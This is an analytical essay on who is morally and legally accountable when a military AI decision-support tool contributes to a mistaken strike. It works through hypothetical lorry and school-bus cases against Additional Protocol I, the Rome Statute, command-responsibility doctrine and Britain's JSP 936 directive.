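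The vehicle tool does not fire anything, and it learns only when the developer retrains it. But Sparrow finds a version of the same problem when people rely on AI for information, such as a fighter pilot whose display labels objects as friend or foe. Matthias describes a closer parallel, software that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but accepted more false alarms, much as the vehicle tool's developer had to weigh missed vehicles against mistaken flags. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if the software's limits were clear beforehand. He also rejects the remedy of having an expert check every result, because the software is meant for places that have no expert.

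### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that a weapon can kill a civilian by mistake without anybody being to blame. They begin with the example of a bridge. An engineer must build it to a required level of reliability, an official must inspect it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If the limit is five tons and the bridge collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector as well. But if it falls in a flood of a kind that comes once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because making it strong enough to survive one would have wasted resources that could do more good elsewhere.

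They divide the duties for autonomous weapons in the same way. Public authorities set the required reliability, engineers build to it, and commanders keep to the permitted conditions of use. Anyone who fails in one of these duties is to blame for the deaths that result. Even if everyone does their duty, the weapon may still kill some civilians, and nobody will be to blame for those deaths.

Authorities could be careless if they were free to set the standard as low as they liked, so Simpson and Müller add two conditions. The weapon must put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. They compare the weapon to a dam above a village that often floods. The dam adds the danger that it could burst, but the villagers are still better off if it makes them less likely to drown.

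The comparison with an all-human force is hard to make, and Simpson and Müller acknowledge that experts disagree about whether autonomous weapons would pass it. For the vehicle tool, the unit would need to know how often analysts working without it mistake farm lorries for military ones, so somebody must have measured this before the tool arrived. Somebody must also be able to show that the standard was right and that everyone followed it. Simpson and Müller give a good reason not to look for a culprit after every death, but the people who set and applied the standard still have much to explain.

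*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that a responsibility gap would not necessarily matter much, because engineers could repair the system to prevent a repeat and people could honour the dead in other ways, such as with a funeral. This is less convincing, because a funeral does not tell the farmer's family why he died, and engineers can repair only the faults that somebody has found.

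### Paying without being at fault

It is reasonable to require control and foresight before punishing someone, but people and organisations can answer for a harm in other ways. Under strict liability, the law can make someone pay for a harm without proof of fault. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that makes a small share of patients hallucinate. The company may owe those patients compensation even though it is justified in selling the drug, which does more good than harm. Even Matthias notes that societies use insurance and taxes to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

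A defence ministry could likewise compensate the farmer's family without first deciding which of the six people had made a mistake, or waiting for experts to work out why a neural network flagged the lorry. But the family might still get no explanation, and a ministry with a large budget might come to treat the payments as a running cost. It would also be unfair to dismiss or imprison an officer without establishing that they had made a mistake. The control and foresight someone must have had to be held accountable therefore depend on the penalty: little for an organisation that has to pay, more for an officer whose career is at stake, and most for one who might go to prison.

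### The commander who accepts the risk

Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control and argues that commanders have enough of it. On his definition, people control an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations where they gave a certain order, and would not happen if they did not give it. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region controls whether the people there face the risk of being bombed, but not whether the weapon bombs one particular column of soldiers, because in slightly different circumstances it would have picked another target. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer is obviously responsible, despite not choosing which captive dies.

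*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a similar point with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car at that moment, but knew about the risk and chose to drive. For the driver to be responsible, it is enough to have foreseen the kind of harm that might happen, without knowing when or where.

Sparrow concedes this for existing weapons, which he likens to long-range artillery. Whoever orders the barrage accepts that some shells may land in the wrong place. He believes the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. Simpson and Müller answer him with his own example of child soldiers. They argue that giving a child a rifle is negligent because children lack the competence to use one properly, so the adults who arm them are responsible for the killings that follow.

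Of the vehicle tool's 293 flags, 198 are mistaken. Suppose the analyst confirms all 95 correct flags and rejects 190 of the mistaken ones. Eight mistakes get through, so about one in 13 of the commander's reports is wrong. A commander who orders a strike on every report cannot tell which strikes will hit something other than a military vehicle, but can expect about eight to.

This reasoning depends on the commander knowing the figure. Himmelreich defends only the claim about control and leaves open whether commanders know enough to be responsible. The outcome his commander controls is that the weapon bombs some target or none, which is so broad that controlling it means little without an idea of the odds. With a decision-support system, the control condition is often easier to meet than the knowledge condition. The strike on this lorry would not have happened without the commander's order,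 but the commander may have had no idea how often such reports are wrong.

The argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. Some harms may be of a kind that nobody could have foreseen, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that these may leave a real gap in responsibility. A more ordinary danger in a large organisation is that the person taking a risk doesn't know about it, even though someone else does. For example, a commander may sign an order without knowing how often the tool is wrong, even though the tester knows. The organisation can close this gap in knowledge by passing the tester's information to the commander.

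### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turns these concerns into two conditions for designers and users. A system must satisfy both to be under meaningful human control.

One of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions is tracking, which requires that the behaviour of the whole system, including its human operators, respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and seemed never to make a mistake. It relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. Checking for tracking therefore means asking whether the output would change if the important facts changed.

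Suppose the commander wants to strike a lorry because it is carrying ammunition. The tool would still flag the same lorry on the same road if it were carrying vegetables, so the tool alone does not track the commander's reason. The whole team might track it if the analyst had another source, such as an intercepted message, that could show which load the lorry was carrying. Without such a source, the team would strike the lorry in either case.

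Tracking also depends on what the users know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than there is. A crew who know about the error can still use the gauge, but it misleads a new crew who have not been told. An experienced analyst may have learned that the tool confuses hay trailers with rocket launchers. If that analyst moves to another unit without telling anyone, the team may stop tracking the difference, even though the software has not changed.

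The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold him or her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn of programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, and of commanders who do not know the limits. Tracing fails in the lorry case because neither the developer nor the commander has both kinds of understanding. The developer knows that the model was trained only on summer pictures but does not feel answerable for strikes, while the commander feels answerable but has never heard about the summer pictures.

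This condition is hard for commanders to meet, even though they do not need to understand neural networks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the staff could switch it off immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will do all this just because a procedure requires it. Users have a duty to check that a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. For the vehicle tool, a designer could start by printing the age of the picture and the tool's error rate on every report.

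Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can satisfy both conditions and still do terrible things. For example, a commander might carry out an unlawful attack with a weapon they know cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. The weapon does what the commander wants and the attack traces back to someone who understood it, so it is at least clear who is to blame.

### Blaming one person, or everyone

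If no one satisfies the tracing condition, blame can easily settle on whoever was closest to the harm. Elish calls an operator who is blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone". The analyst in the lorry case is exposed because his or her name is on the report and anyone can see that he or she confirmed the flag. The developer chose the threshold months earlier in a company office, and the investigators may never ask about it.

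In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, submitted as evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark describes a "predesignated scapegoat", a person who takes the blame for something an AI system did but who clearly could not have understood it or intervened. He objects that this is unfair to the scapegoat and leaves the real source of the wrongdoing unknown. If the unit replaces the analyst but keeps the workload and the threshold, the next analyst is likely to make the same mistake.

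People who rely on a machine still bear some responsibility for the outcome. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares a soldier who kills a terror suspect with a pistol to one who tries to kill the same suspect with a drone. A manufacturing fault makes the drone identify the wrong person, and the soldier orders it to fire. Most people would probably consider the second soldier less responsible than the first, but still responsible.

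Better records may help to establish how much each person could have done. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the American defence study centre DKI APCSS, points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, while an AI system can record the information considered and the options rejected. Such a record does not excuse a commander, and may provide the evidence needed to hold them to account. But its value depends on what it covers. A log showing that the analyst pressed "confirm" after 25 seconds looks like evidence of carelessness unless investigators also know who allowed two hours for 293 images, or about 25 seconds each.

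Blame can also spread so widely that nobody feels it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized near Zeebrugge, Belgium, in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors had gone to sleep, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had not installed warning lights. Several people were at fault, so there was no responsibility gap, but it was difficult to work out who was responsible for what, and to what extent.

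It is more useful to separate the decisions that led to the strike and ask who should answer for each than to give each of the six people a sixth of the blame for the lorry. Splitting the blame would be a mistake because responsibility is not a fixed quantity, and the analyst's poor check does not make the commander's decision any more careful. Boardman and McNeish include a similar task in their examples of oversight during deployment, which list recording who is responsible and accountable for an AI system's effects alongside monitoring whether people follow the rules.

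### A four-part test

The arguments above suggest a test of whether an organisation can fairly hold someone accountable for a particular decision. It is a synthesis of those arguments and not an official standard. The person must have:

- **authority** to make, change or refuse the decision;
- **adequate information** about the situation and the system's limits, or a reasonable chance to get it;
- **time and means** to change the outcome;
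- **a duty to explain** the decision to somebody who can impose consequences.

Requiring authority, information and means keeps people from being blamed for things they could not affect. They must also have a duty to explain the decision, which protects everyone else, because a well-informed commander whom nobody ever questions has control but is not accountable. This test is for judging what is fair, and a court considering criminal or command liability will apply its own rules.

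The analyst decided to confirm the flag and could have rejected it, but had no authority over the strike and so cannot fairly be held accountable for the strike as a whole. Whether the analyst is accountable for the confirmation depends on the working conditions. With less than 25 seconds for each image and no chance to consult other intelligence, the analyst lacks the information and time that accountability requires. An analyst who had two minutes, a second source and the option of marking an image "uncertain" would be accountable, and should have to explain why the report described a farm lorry as a military vehicle.

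The commander had authority to refuse the strike and has to answer to superiors. If a drone was available for another look, the commander also had the means to avoid the mistake. It is less clear whether the commander had enough information. If nobody told the commander that one report in 13 is wrong, and there was no reasonable way to find out, it would be unfair to hold the commander accountable for trusting the tool too much. But if the report gave the time of the picture, the commander knew that it was three hours old and could understand, without any knowledge of AI, that the lorries might have moved. In that case, the commander meets the conditions for accountability for striking without a newer picture. A commander who could have asked about the tool's error rate but never did also has a poor excuse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares such ignorance to that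 of a driver who does not know that it is forbidden to drive through a red light, which drivers have a duty to know.

The project owner had no part in this strike and may never have heard of it, but did decide to accept the tool into service. The owner had the authority to make that decision, the test results and probably months to think, and could have refused to accept the tool until its reports showed an error rate. The duty to explain is the part of accountability most likely to be missing, because the owner may have moved to another post by the time of the strike. Unless the organisation has arranged for the owner or a successor to answer questions about the acceptance, the owner will escape accountability despite being otherwise well placed to bear it.

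An organisation could try to abuse the test by keeping its people so badly informed that none of them would ever pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a drunk driver suggests a reply. The driver may be unable to control the car at the time of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink while knowing they would drive. Similarly, a senior officer who decides to withhold error rates from commanders can be accountable for that decision if the officer knew what the figures were for and could have shared them.

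Somebody should also have decided how many images one analyst could safely check in two hours. That number strongly affected whether anyone would notice the farmer's lorry, yet none of the six people was clearly responsible for setting it. A staff officer may have set the shifts without knowing how many flags the tool produced, or the number may have risen as the drone flew more often. Before the next flight, the unit needs to give a named person the authority to limit the number of images or bring in another analyst. That person also needs the figures to make the decision and a duty to explain it.

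## Which legal duties fall on which roles

The law of armed conflict relies on general duties, and no treaty limits, for example, how many images one analyst may check in two hours. Each duty may fall on a state, the people planning an attack or a commander with troops to supervise, but never on a machine. Spadaro (2023) explains in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that weapons have no legal personality under international law, so they cannot owe duties, break rules or stand trial. In the *Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), UK ministers agreed that responsibility for using a weapon cannot be transferred to a machine.

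Most of the relevant rules for wars between states are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The protocol never mentions AI, but hardly anyone doubts that it applies. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, cite a December 2024 United Nations resolution, passed by 159 votes to two, which affirms that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life. They also show that most of the actual duties concern use and very few concern design.

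### Before the tool reaches a unit

The earliest duty is legal review. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state can assign the review to a standing committee or a single official. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that reviewers need to know more than the law of armed conflict, because the review covers every rule of international law that binds the state.

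Reviewers must also understand the technology well enough to question its engineers. Good test results may be partly due to luck if nobody can explain them, and they may not hold in places the training data did not cover. An enemy can also interfere, for instance by altering a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport. If the engineers cannot satisfy them on these points, Buchan expects reviewers to restrict the system to predictable surroundings, require direct human control or refuse approval.

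No outside body checks these reviews. When states were drafting the protocol, some proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the proposal got little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 states are known to conduct reviews, and most reviews are secret. A state that buys a system must do its own review even if the seller's government has done one, as Vestner and Borgesano note in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025).

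Companies have few direct duties at this stage. Article 36 does not apply to a firm that develops a targeting tool independently of any government. It also does not stop a state from developing or possessing something it could not lawfully use. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to "ensure respect" for their rules. Britain accepts that this duty covers everyone within its jurisdiction, from which Sari and Evans infer that it covers AI developers. Under the Geneva Conventions Act 1957, British courts can convict anyone who commits, aids, abets or procures a grave breach, one of the most serious violations of the conventions or the protocol. But those offences concern what happens in war, so they give an engineer little guidance on design.

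Sari and Evans criticise the Ministry of Defence for leaving this gap. They count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in JSP 936's discussion of legal and ethical questions. A company could therefore spend years on a product before learning that British forces cannot lawfully use it as intended. The European Union's AI Act does not fill the gap in EU countries, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sells a military image-recognition model to a civilian police force, the exemption does not cover the police's use of it.

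### Planning, launching and stopping an attack

Most of the protocol's duties begin when somebody has a particular attack in mind. Article 57 places the duty to take precautions, including in the choice of means and methods, on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a headquarters that can choose when to attack must be more certain than a patrol returning fire in an ambush.

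Sari and Evans apply these duties to a training scenario that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped produce. In the scenario, a decision-support system relies on flawed data about civilian movements, and a commander who follows its recommendation causes excessive civilian harm. They find two ways the commander could have acted lawfully.

One option was to rely on the system, if there were good grounds to believe that it checked targets as thoroughly as the law requires. Somebody would first have had to turn "a high level of certainty" into a number, and there is no agreement on whether that means 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The commander would also have had to consider any other information reasonably available. The other option was for staff to review the output themselves, which would have given up much of the time the software saved. Sari and Evans compare doing neither to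 flipping a coin. A commander who properly followed either option did not break these rules, however many civilians died unexpectedly, because the decision's legality depends on what the commander could reasonably have known when making it.

Forces are likely to cite time pressure as an excuse for skipping such checks. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) rejects that excuse where a force has deliberately shortened the time for verifying targets. This is reasonable when planners chose the pace, but the same reasoning does not cover a ship's crew forced to react quickly to a missile attack.

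The duty to cancel or suspend an attack can fall on more people, because Article 57 does not assign it to a particular role. It applies once "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A drone operator who sees children at the windows must therefore abort the strike if possible, even if the commander has approved it.

Under Article 82, states must ensure that legal advisers "are available, when necessary" to commanders. The duty falls on the state, and the article gives the adviser no veto. In a hypothetical scenario published in The Cove, an Australian Army professional forum, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI system, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds to give advice. The system reports a confidence of 0.94, but neither the commander nor the legal officer built or reviewed it. The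 state has made an adviser available, but the adviser can do little beyond asking whether anyone has confirmed the target without the AI.

Articles 86 and 87 cover commanders and other superiors. States must require commanders to prevent breaches by their troops and by "other persons under their control", and to stop and report any that occur. Those other persons could include a contractor working in a targeting cell. Superiors can face criminal or disciplinary penalties for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or should have concluded it from the information they had, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it.

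### State, individual and command responsibility

Under Article 91, a state that violates the protocol must pay compensation "if the case demands", and it is responsible for everything its armed forces do. It remains responsible even if a soldier disobeyed orders. A private company's conduct also counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The state can be held responsible before anyone has identified a guilty individual. If an individual is tried, the state still remains responsible, as Article 25 of the Rome Statute confirms.

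The *Rome Statute* (1998) is the treaty under which the International Criminal Court, a permanent court in The Hague, tries people for war crimes and other grave crimes. The court has jurisdiction only over natural persons, so it cannot try companies or machines. It can convict people who commit or order a crime, or who assist one "for the purpose of facilitating" it.

Unless another provision sets a different standard, Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge". People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The war crime of attacking civilians means intentionally directing an attack against them. A commander who honestly believes a bus is an army lorry does not have that intention, even if the belief is careless. A strike can therefore break Article 57 and make the state responsible without anyone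 having committed a crime the court can punish.

Command responsibility, under Article 28, has a lower threshold. Military commanders are liable if they knew or "should have known" that forces under their effective control were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to take reasonable measures. The test for civilian superiors is stricter, requiring that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Both tests apply only when subordinates have committed crimes that the superior failed to deal with, so they do not cover carelessness in the superior's own targeting decision.

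### States outside the treaties

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. About 125 states have joined the Rome Statute. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Turkey have not, but the International Criminal Court can still try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory. Britain and Australia have joined both treaties.

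States that have not joined a treaty must still follow customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as legally binding. Customary law includes distinction, proportionality, the basic duty to take precautions, and command responsibility. It also applies in civil wars, which the protocol mostly does not cover.

The main uncertainty is whether customary law requires states to review the legality of weapons. Because most states have accepted Article 36 by treaty, it is hard to tell whether they would feel obliged to conduct reviews without it. The practice of states outside the treaty therefore matters more than usual. Buchan reports that the United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects custom. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a customary duty.

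Every state has a duty to "ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. Buchan argues that a state cannot meet this duty without reviewing a weapon before fielding it, which makes the duty a partial substitute for Article 36. The review could start later than one under Article 36 and would cover only the law of armed conflict.

### Who owes what

The table applies these rules to the six people who shape the vehicle-finding tool, and to the state, the person who carries out a strike and a more senior commander. Ministries also create their own posts, such as Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officer, but these carry no separate duties under the treaties.

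| Role | Duty | When it applies | Knowledge it presupposes | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Review new weapons, means and methods; provide legal advisers; compensate for violations | From first study until after an attack | What the system does in its expected uses | Other states; international courts where they have jurisdiction |
| Project owner and tester | Supply sound evidence for the state's review | Before service and after important changes | Test results and their limits | The ministry |
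| Developer | Avoid helping anyone to commit a war crime; little else directly | From design to technical support during operations | That the work will help somebody commit a crime | National courts; the customer, through the contract |
| Analyst | Help to verify the target, at least when preparing a particular attack | Before the attack | How reliable the flag is and what other sources show | Superiors and military courts |
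| Commander | Verify the target, limit civilian harm, refrain from or stop an unlawful attack | Before and during the attack | Information reasonably available at the time | Superiors, military and national courts; the International Criminal Court for some crimes |
| Person carrying out the strike | Stop if the target is plainly not military | Until it is too late to stop | What he or she can see or learn in time | The same bodies as for the commander |
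| Legal adviser | Give competent advice, as national rules require | During review and planning | The law, and enough about the system to ask the right questions | The ministry and professional regulators |
| Senior commander | Prevent, stop and report subordinates' breaches | Before, during and after an attack | That subordinates are committing breaches, or information pointing to it | Military and national courts; the International Criminal Court for some crimes |

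The International Criminal Court acts only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate or prosecute, so in practice most enforcement depends on the state whose forces carried out the strike.

### A strike on a school bus

The tool flags a school bus as a military vehicle on a clear summer morning, in conditions it was tested for. The analyst studies the image for two minutes and confirms the flag. A second source has reported army lorries on the same road. The commander, who knows how often the tool is wrong, approves a strike based on a picture that is 20 minutes old, and the missile kills children.

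If the commander could not feasibly have made a better check, Sari and Evans's analysis suggests that nobody broke Article 57. Nobody intended to attack civilians either, so there was no war crime. The state might still offer the families money, as governments sometimes do without admitting a violation. The result would change if the drone's camera had shown the children in time and the operator had not aborted the attack, because the mistake would then have been apparent.

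Suppose instead that the developer hid the tool's error rate for buses. The test report gives the correct overall error rate of 2 per cent, or 198 mistaken flags in 9,900 images. It omits that the tool mistakenly flagged 120 of the 200 images containing buses, or 60 per cent, compared with 78 of the other 9,700, or 0.8 per cent. The commander made a reasonable decision based on misleading information and is no more liable than before.

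The developer is now the person most at fault, but a war crimes charge would probably fail. A person can be an accomplice only if someone else commits a crime, and neither the analyst nor the commander did. The Rome Statute would also require the developer to have acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. The developer is more likely to be held liable under national fraud and contract law, and the ministry could sue. The state may also be at fault, because a careful reviewer would have asked for separate results on buses, ambulances and farm vehicles before accepting an average.

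Now suppose the developer disclosed the problem and the commander ignored it. The analyst's report warned that the tool often mistakes buses for military vehicles. The vehicle posed no immediate threat, and a second drone could have checked it within ten minutes. The commander struck without that check and so failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, which makes the state responsible for a violation. The developer and the analyst gave the warning they should have given. The commander's superiors have no criminal liability unless the commander committed a crime.

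Whether there was a crime depends on the commander's state of mind. By the Rome Statute's standard, a commander intended to attack civilians if they were practically certain that the vehicle was a school bus, but not if they thought it was probably military. Even without that intent, a British officer could face a court martial, because negligently performing a duty is an offence under the Armed Forces Act 2006.

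In another version, there is no warning about buses, but the unit uses the tool at dusk in winter when the tester approved it only for pictures taken in summer daylight. If the limits were clearly stated, the developer has a good defence. A commander who knew the limits and relied on the flag without an independent check probably broke Article 57. The strike might even count as indiscriminate, since Sari and Evans argue that unsupported reliance on a system may mean nobody has really directed the attack at a military target.

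If headquarters extended the tool to winter use without telling the commander, scrutiny shifts from the commander to the officer who made that decision. The state is responsible for both officers' conduct, so it would struggle to argue that the strike was a reasonable mistake when its own headquarters had the information the commander lacked. Britain would also have to explain why it had not reviewed the tool again, assuming the tool needed review. The Ministry of Defence said in 2016 that a change in a system's use or capability leads to further review (quoted in Buchan).

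### Developers and the words "plan or decide upon"

Article 57 did not apply to the developer in any version of the bus case, on the assumption that building a tool is not planning an attack. That assumption may be wrong. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as a process of several stages in which people narrow a pool of candidates. A developer who sets a threshold does some of this narrowing. The argument for applying Article 57 to developers is stronger for an autonomous weapon, because its engineers may decide which shapes it will treat as targets.

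Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, regard developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders, each exercising authority over part of an AI system's deployment. They argue that some of these people influence the choice of targets more than an officer in the field does.

The wording of Article 57, however, suggests that its duties do not fall on developers. It refers to "an attack", and its duties make sense only for someone who can check a particular target and weigh the harm expected from striking it. A developer working two years earlier does not know that there will be a war or that a bus will be on the road. If the duties fell on everyone who influenced the outcome, they would also fall on the people who labelled the training images.

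The better dividing line is whether the developer knows about a particular operation and helps to shape it. The article does not cover an engineer who sells a tool with a fixed threshold. If the same engineer works at a headquarters and lowers the threshold because a particular mission needs more targets, the engineer is helping to plan attacks and should have to take precautions. Software companies increasingly work alongside the units that use their products, so this second situation may become common.

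### Recklessness

A reckless person knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. The commander who ignored the warning about buses may have been reckless. In the 2003 case of General Stanislav Galić, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians under the protocol could include recklessness. A national court applying the protocol's rules on grave breaches might follow that ruling.

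Judges at the International Criminal Court have taken a narrower view, interpreting Article 30 as requiring virtual certainty about the consequence, which excludes recklessness. The article applies "unless otherwise provided", but an exception is hard to find for the crime of attacking civilians, because the statute defines it as "intentionally" directing an attack against them.

AI makes the distinction between risk and certainty harder to apply, because testers can measure error rates in advance. If one in 13 of the analyst's reports is wrong, each strike has a 92 per cent chance of hitting a military vehicle. Over 60 strikes, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is more than 99 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that a commander who approves all 60 is aware that a mistaken attack will occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that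 the law judges each attack separately, and that the commander aimed every one at a military vehicle.

Israel used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark suspected militants. Scharf and Bazzy cite press reports that it initially flagged as many as 37,000 men and had an error rate of up to ten per cent, which would mean as many as 3,700 people wrongly marked. According to The Cove, the Israeli military called the reported figures baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

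Scharf and Bazzy want criminal liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. Otherwise, commanders can avoid guilt by choosing not to look closely. The main objection is that every commander acts on uncertain information, so a known chance of error cannot be a crime in itself. That is a good reason not to punish all risk-taking, but recklessness covers only unjustified risks. It is hard to justify striking a vehicle whose status is in doubt when a second drone could check it within ten minutes. There is a sound case for making such recklessness a crime, but doing so at the International Criminal Court would probably require amending its statute.

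### Machines as subordinates

Command responsibility appeals to people who want to avoid the problem of intent, because "should have known" is easier to prove. In *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility* (2020), Buchan and Tsagourias apply it directly to machines. They argue that a person's control over an autonomous weapon resembles a commander's control over soldiers, since people can direct the weapon, limit where it operates and withdraw it. A machine cannot have a guilty mind, but they maintain that it can carry out the outward act of a crime, such as attacking civilians. They consider this enough for command responsibility, just as a superior can be liable when a subordinate has an excuse such as mental incapacity.

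Scharf and Bazzy take a similar approach and call AI systems "digital subordinates". A commander's traditional duties are to train subordinates, step in to prevent violations and discipline those who commit them. For AI, training would mean careful design and testing, and stepping in would mean monitoring the system and overriding it. Since nobody can discipline software, any punishment would go to the people behind it.

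Spadaro objects to treating machines as subordinates because armies also direct, limit and withdraw rifles and missiles, which nobody calls subordinates. When the International Criminal Court tried Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, its judges looked for signs of effective control, such as the power to promote, remove or discipline members of a force. These powers make sense only over people. An excuse is an exceptional reason not to punish somebody who could normally be guilty, so it cannot apply to a machine, which can never be guilty. A commander could also never fulfil the duty to send a subordinate's case to prosecutors if the subordinate were a machine.

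Spadaro has the better argument about current law. Scharf and Bazzy propose moving the punishment to humans, which deals with the problem of discipline but still leaves no underlying crime by a subordinate. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and calling software a subordinate comes close to that. Scharf and Bazzy present their idea as something for courts to develop, but if states want to punish commanders for negligent use of AI, they could create that offence openly.

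The existing doctrine still covers the people who work with the machine. If an analyst deliberately misidentifies school buses as military vehicles, and the analyst's superior should have known and did nothing, the superior can be liable for the analyst's crime. Applying the law to the commander in the bus case doesn't require a legal fiction either, because that commander gave the order personally.

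### Legal review of decision-support tools

Article 36 covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, but the protocol does not define these terms. The vehicle tool is clearly not a weapon, but Buchan would still review it as a means of warfare, a category that covers equipment with a direct impact on a force's ability to attack. On this view, Lavender qualifies because it helps people identify targets, even though humans make the final decisions. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not qualify.

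Sari and Evans define a means of attack more narrowly, as a weapon together with whatever it needs to work. The vehicle tool falls outside this definition because a missile can fly without it. They say the tool is not a method of attack either, because it does not determine how the attack takes place, and they compare it to a computer used to prepare slides for a targeting meeting. They make an exception for a system that sends its nominated targets straight to the forces that will strike them, with no decision in between. Such a system would be a method of attack because it would automate the decision to attack.

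The disagreement has consequences beyond Article 36. If the tool is neither a means nor a method, the duty to choose means and methods that spare civilians does not apply to the choice of tool, though the duties to verify targets and avoid excessive harm still apply. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review a tool like this at all.

Buchan's reading fits the purpose of Article 36 better, since a flaw in the vehicle tool could cause hundreds of mistaken reports before anyone noticed. Sari and Evans are right that the duty to review needs a limit, because almost any office software can influence an attack. But their exception depends on whether someone makes a decision between the recommendation and the strike, and an analyst with 25 seconds for each image may not be making a real one. A state can avoid the dispute by adopting a policy of reviewing every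 tool that recommends targets, even if the treaty doesn't require it.

It would then have to decide when to repeat the review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their lifecycle. The article in The Cove calls for Australia to publish a rule for decision-support tools as well, covering updates, retraining and replacement of the model. Buchan considers continuous review unnecessary and would require a new review only after a material change. Retraining the vehicle tool on winter pictures would probably count as material, because it changes which vehicles the analyst sees, but a new layout for the analyst's screen probably would not, unless it hid the warning about buses.

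## Naming accountable people in development, supply and handover

A legal review determines whether a state may use a system, but not who will be accountable for it afterwards. In the lorry case, nobody was clearly responsible even for the analyst's workload. Defence organisations try to prevent such gaps by assigning accountability before a system enters use. Britain's rules for this are in the directive JSP 936.

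### Posts and statements in the British directive

The UK Ministry of Defence holds that others share responsibility with the operator for an AI system's behaviour. JSP 936 requires the "governance chain" above a project to identify who is responsible for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. For the vehicle tool, one person might be responsible for the labels on the pictures, another for the threshold and a third for the length of the analyst's shift.

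Paragraph 58 of the directive requires an overall statement, for every agreed context of use, of where people exercise context-appropriate human involvement and who is ultimately responsible and accountable for using the system. If the context changes, the organisation must re-examine both. For the vehicle tool in summer, the statement might record that the analyst spends at least two minutes on each flag and may reject it, that the commander is accountable for any strike, and that a named staff officer limits the number of images per shift. Paragraph 58 does not specify who must write the statement.

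Each of the ministry's main organisations must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that all its AI projects have suitable assurance. Assurance means evidence that a system and its users are fit for a stated use. Whoever leads a medium- or high-risk project must tell this officer about it. Large or ethically risky projects "should" also have an ethics manager and an independent check. The directive uses "must" for obligations and "should" for recommendations, so these projects can go ahead without an ethics manager or an independent check.

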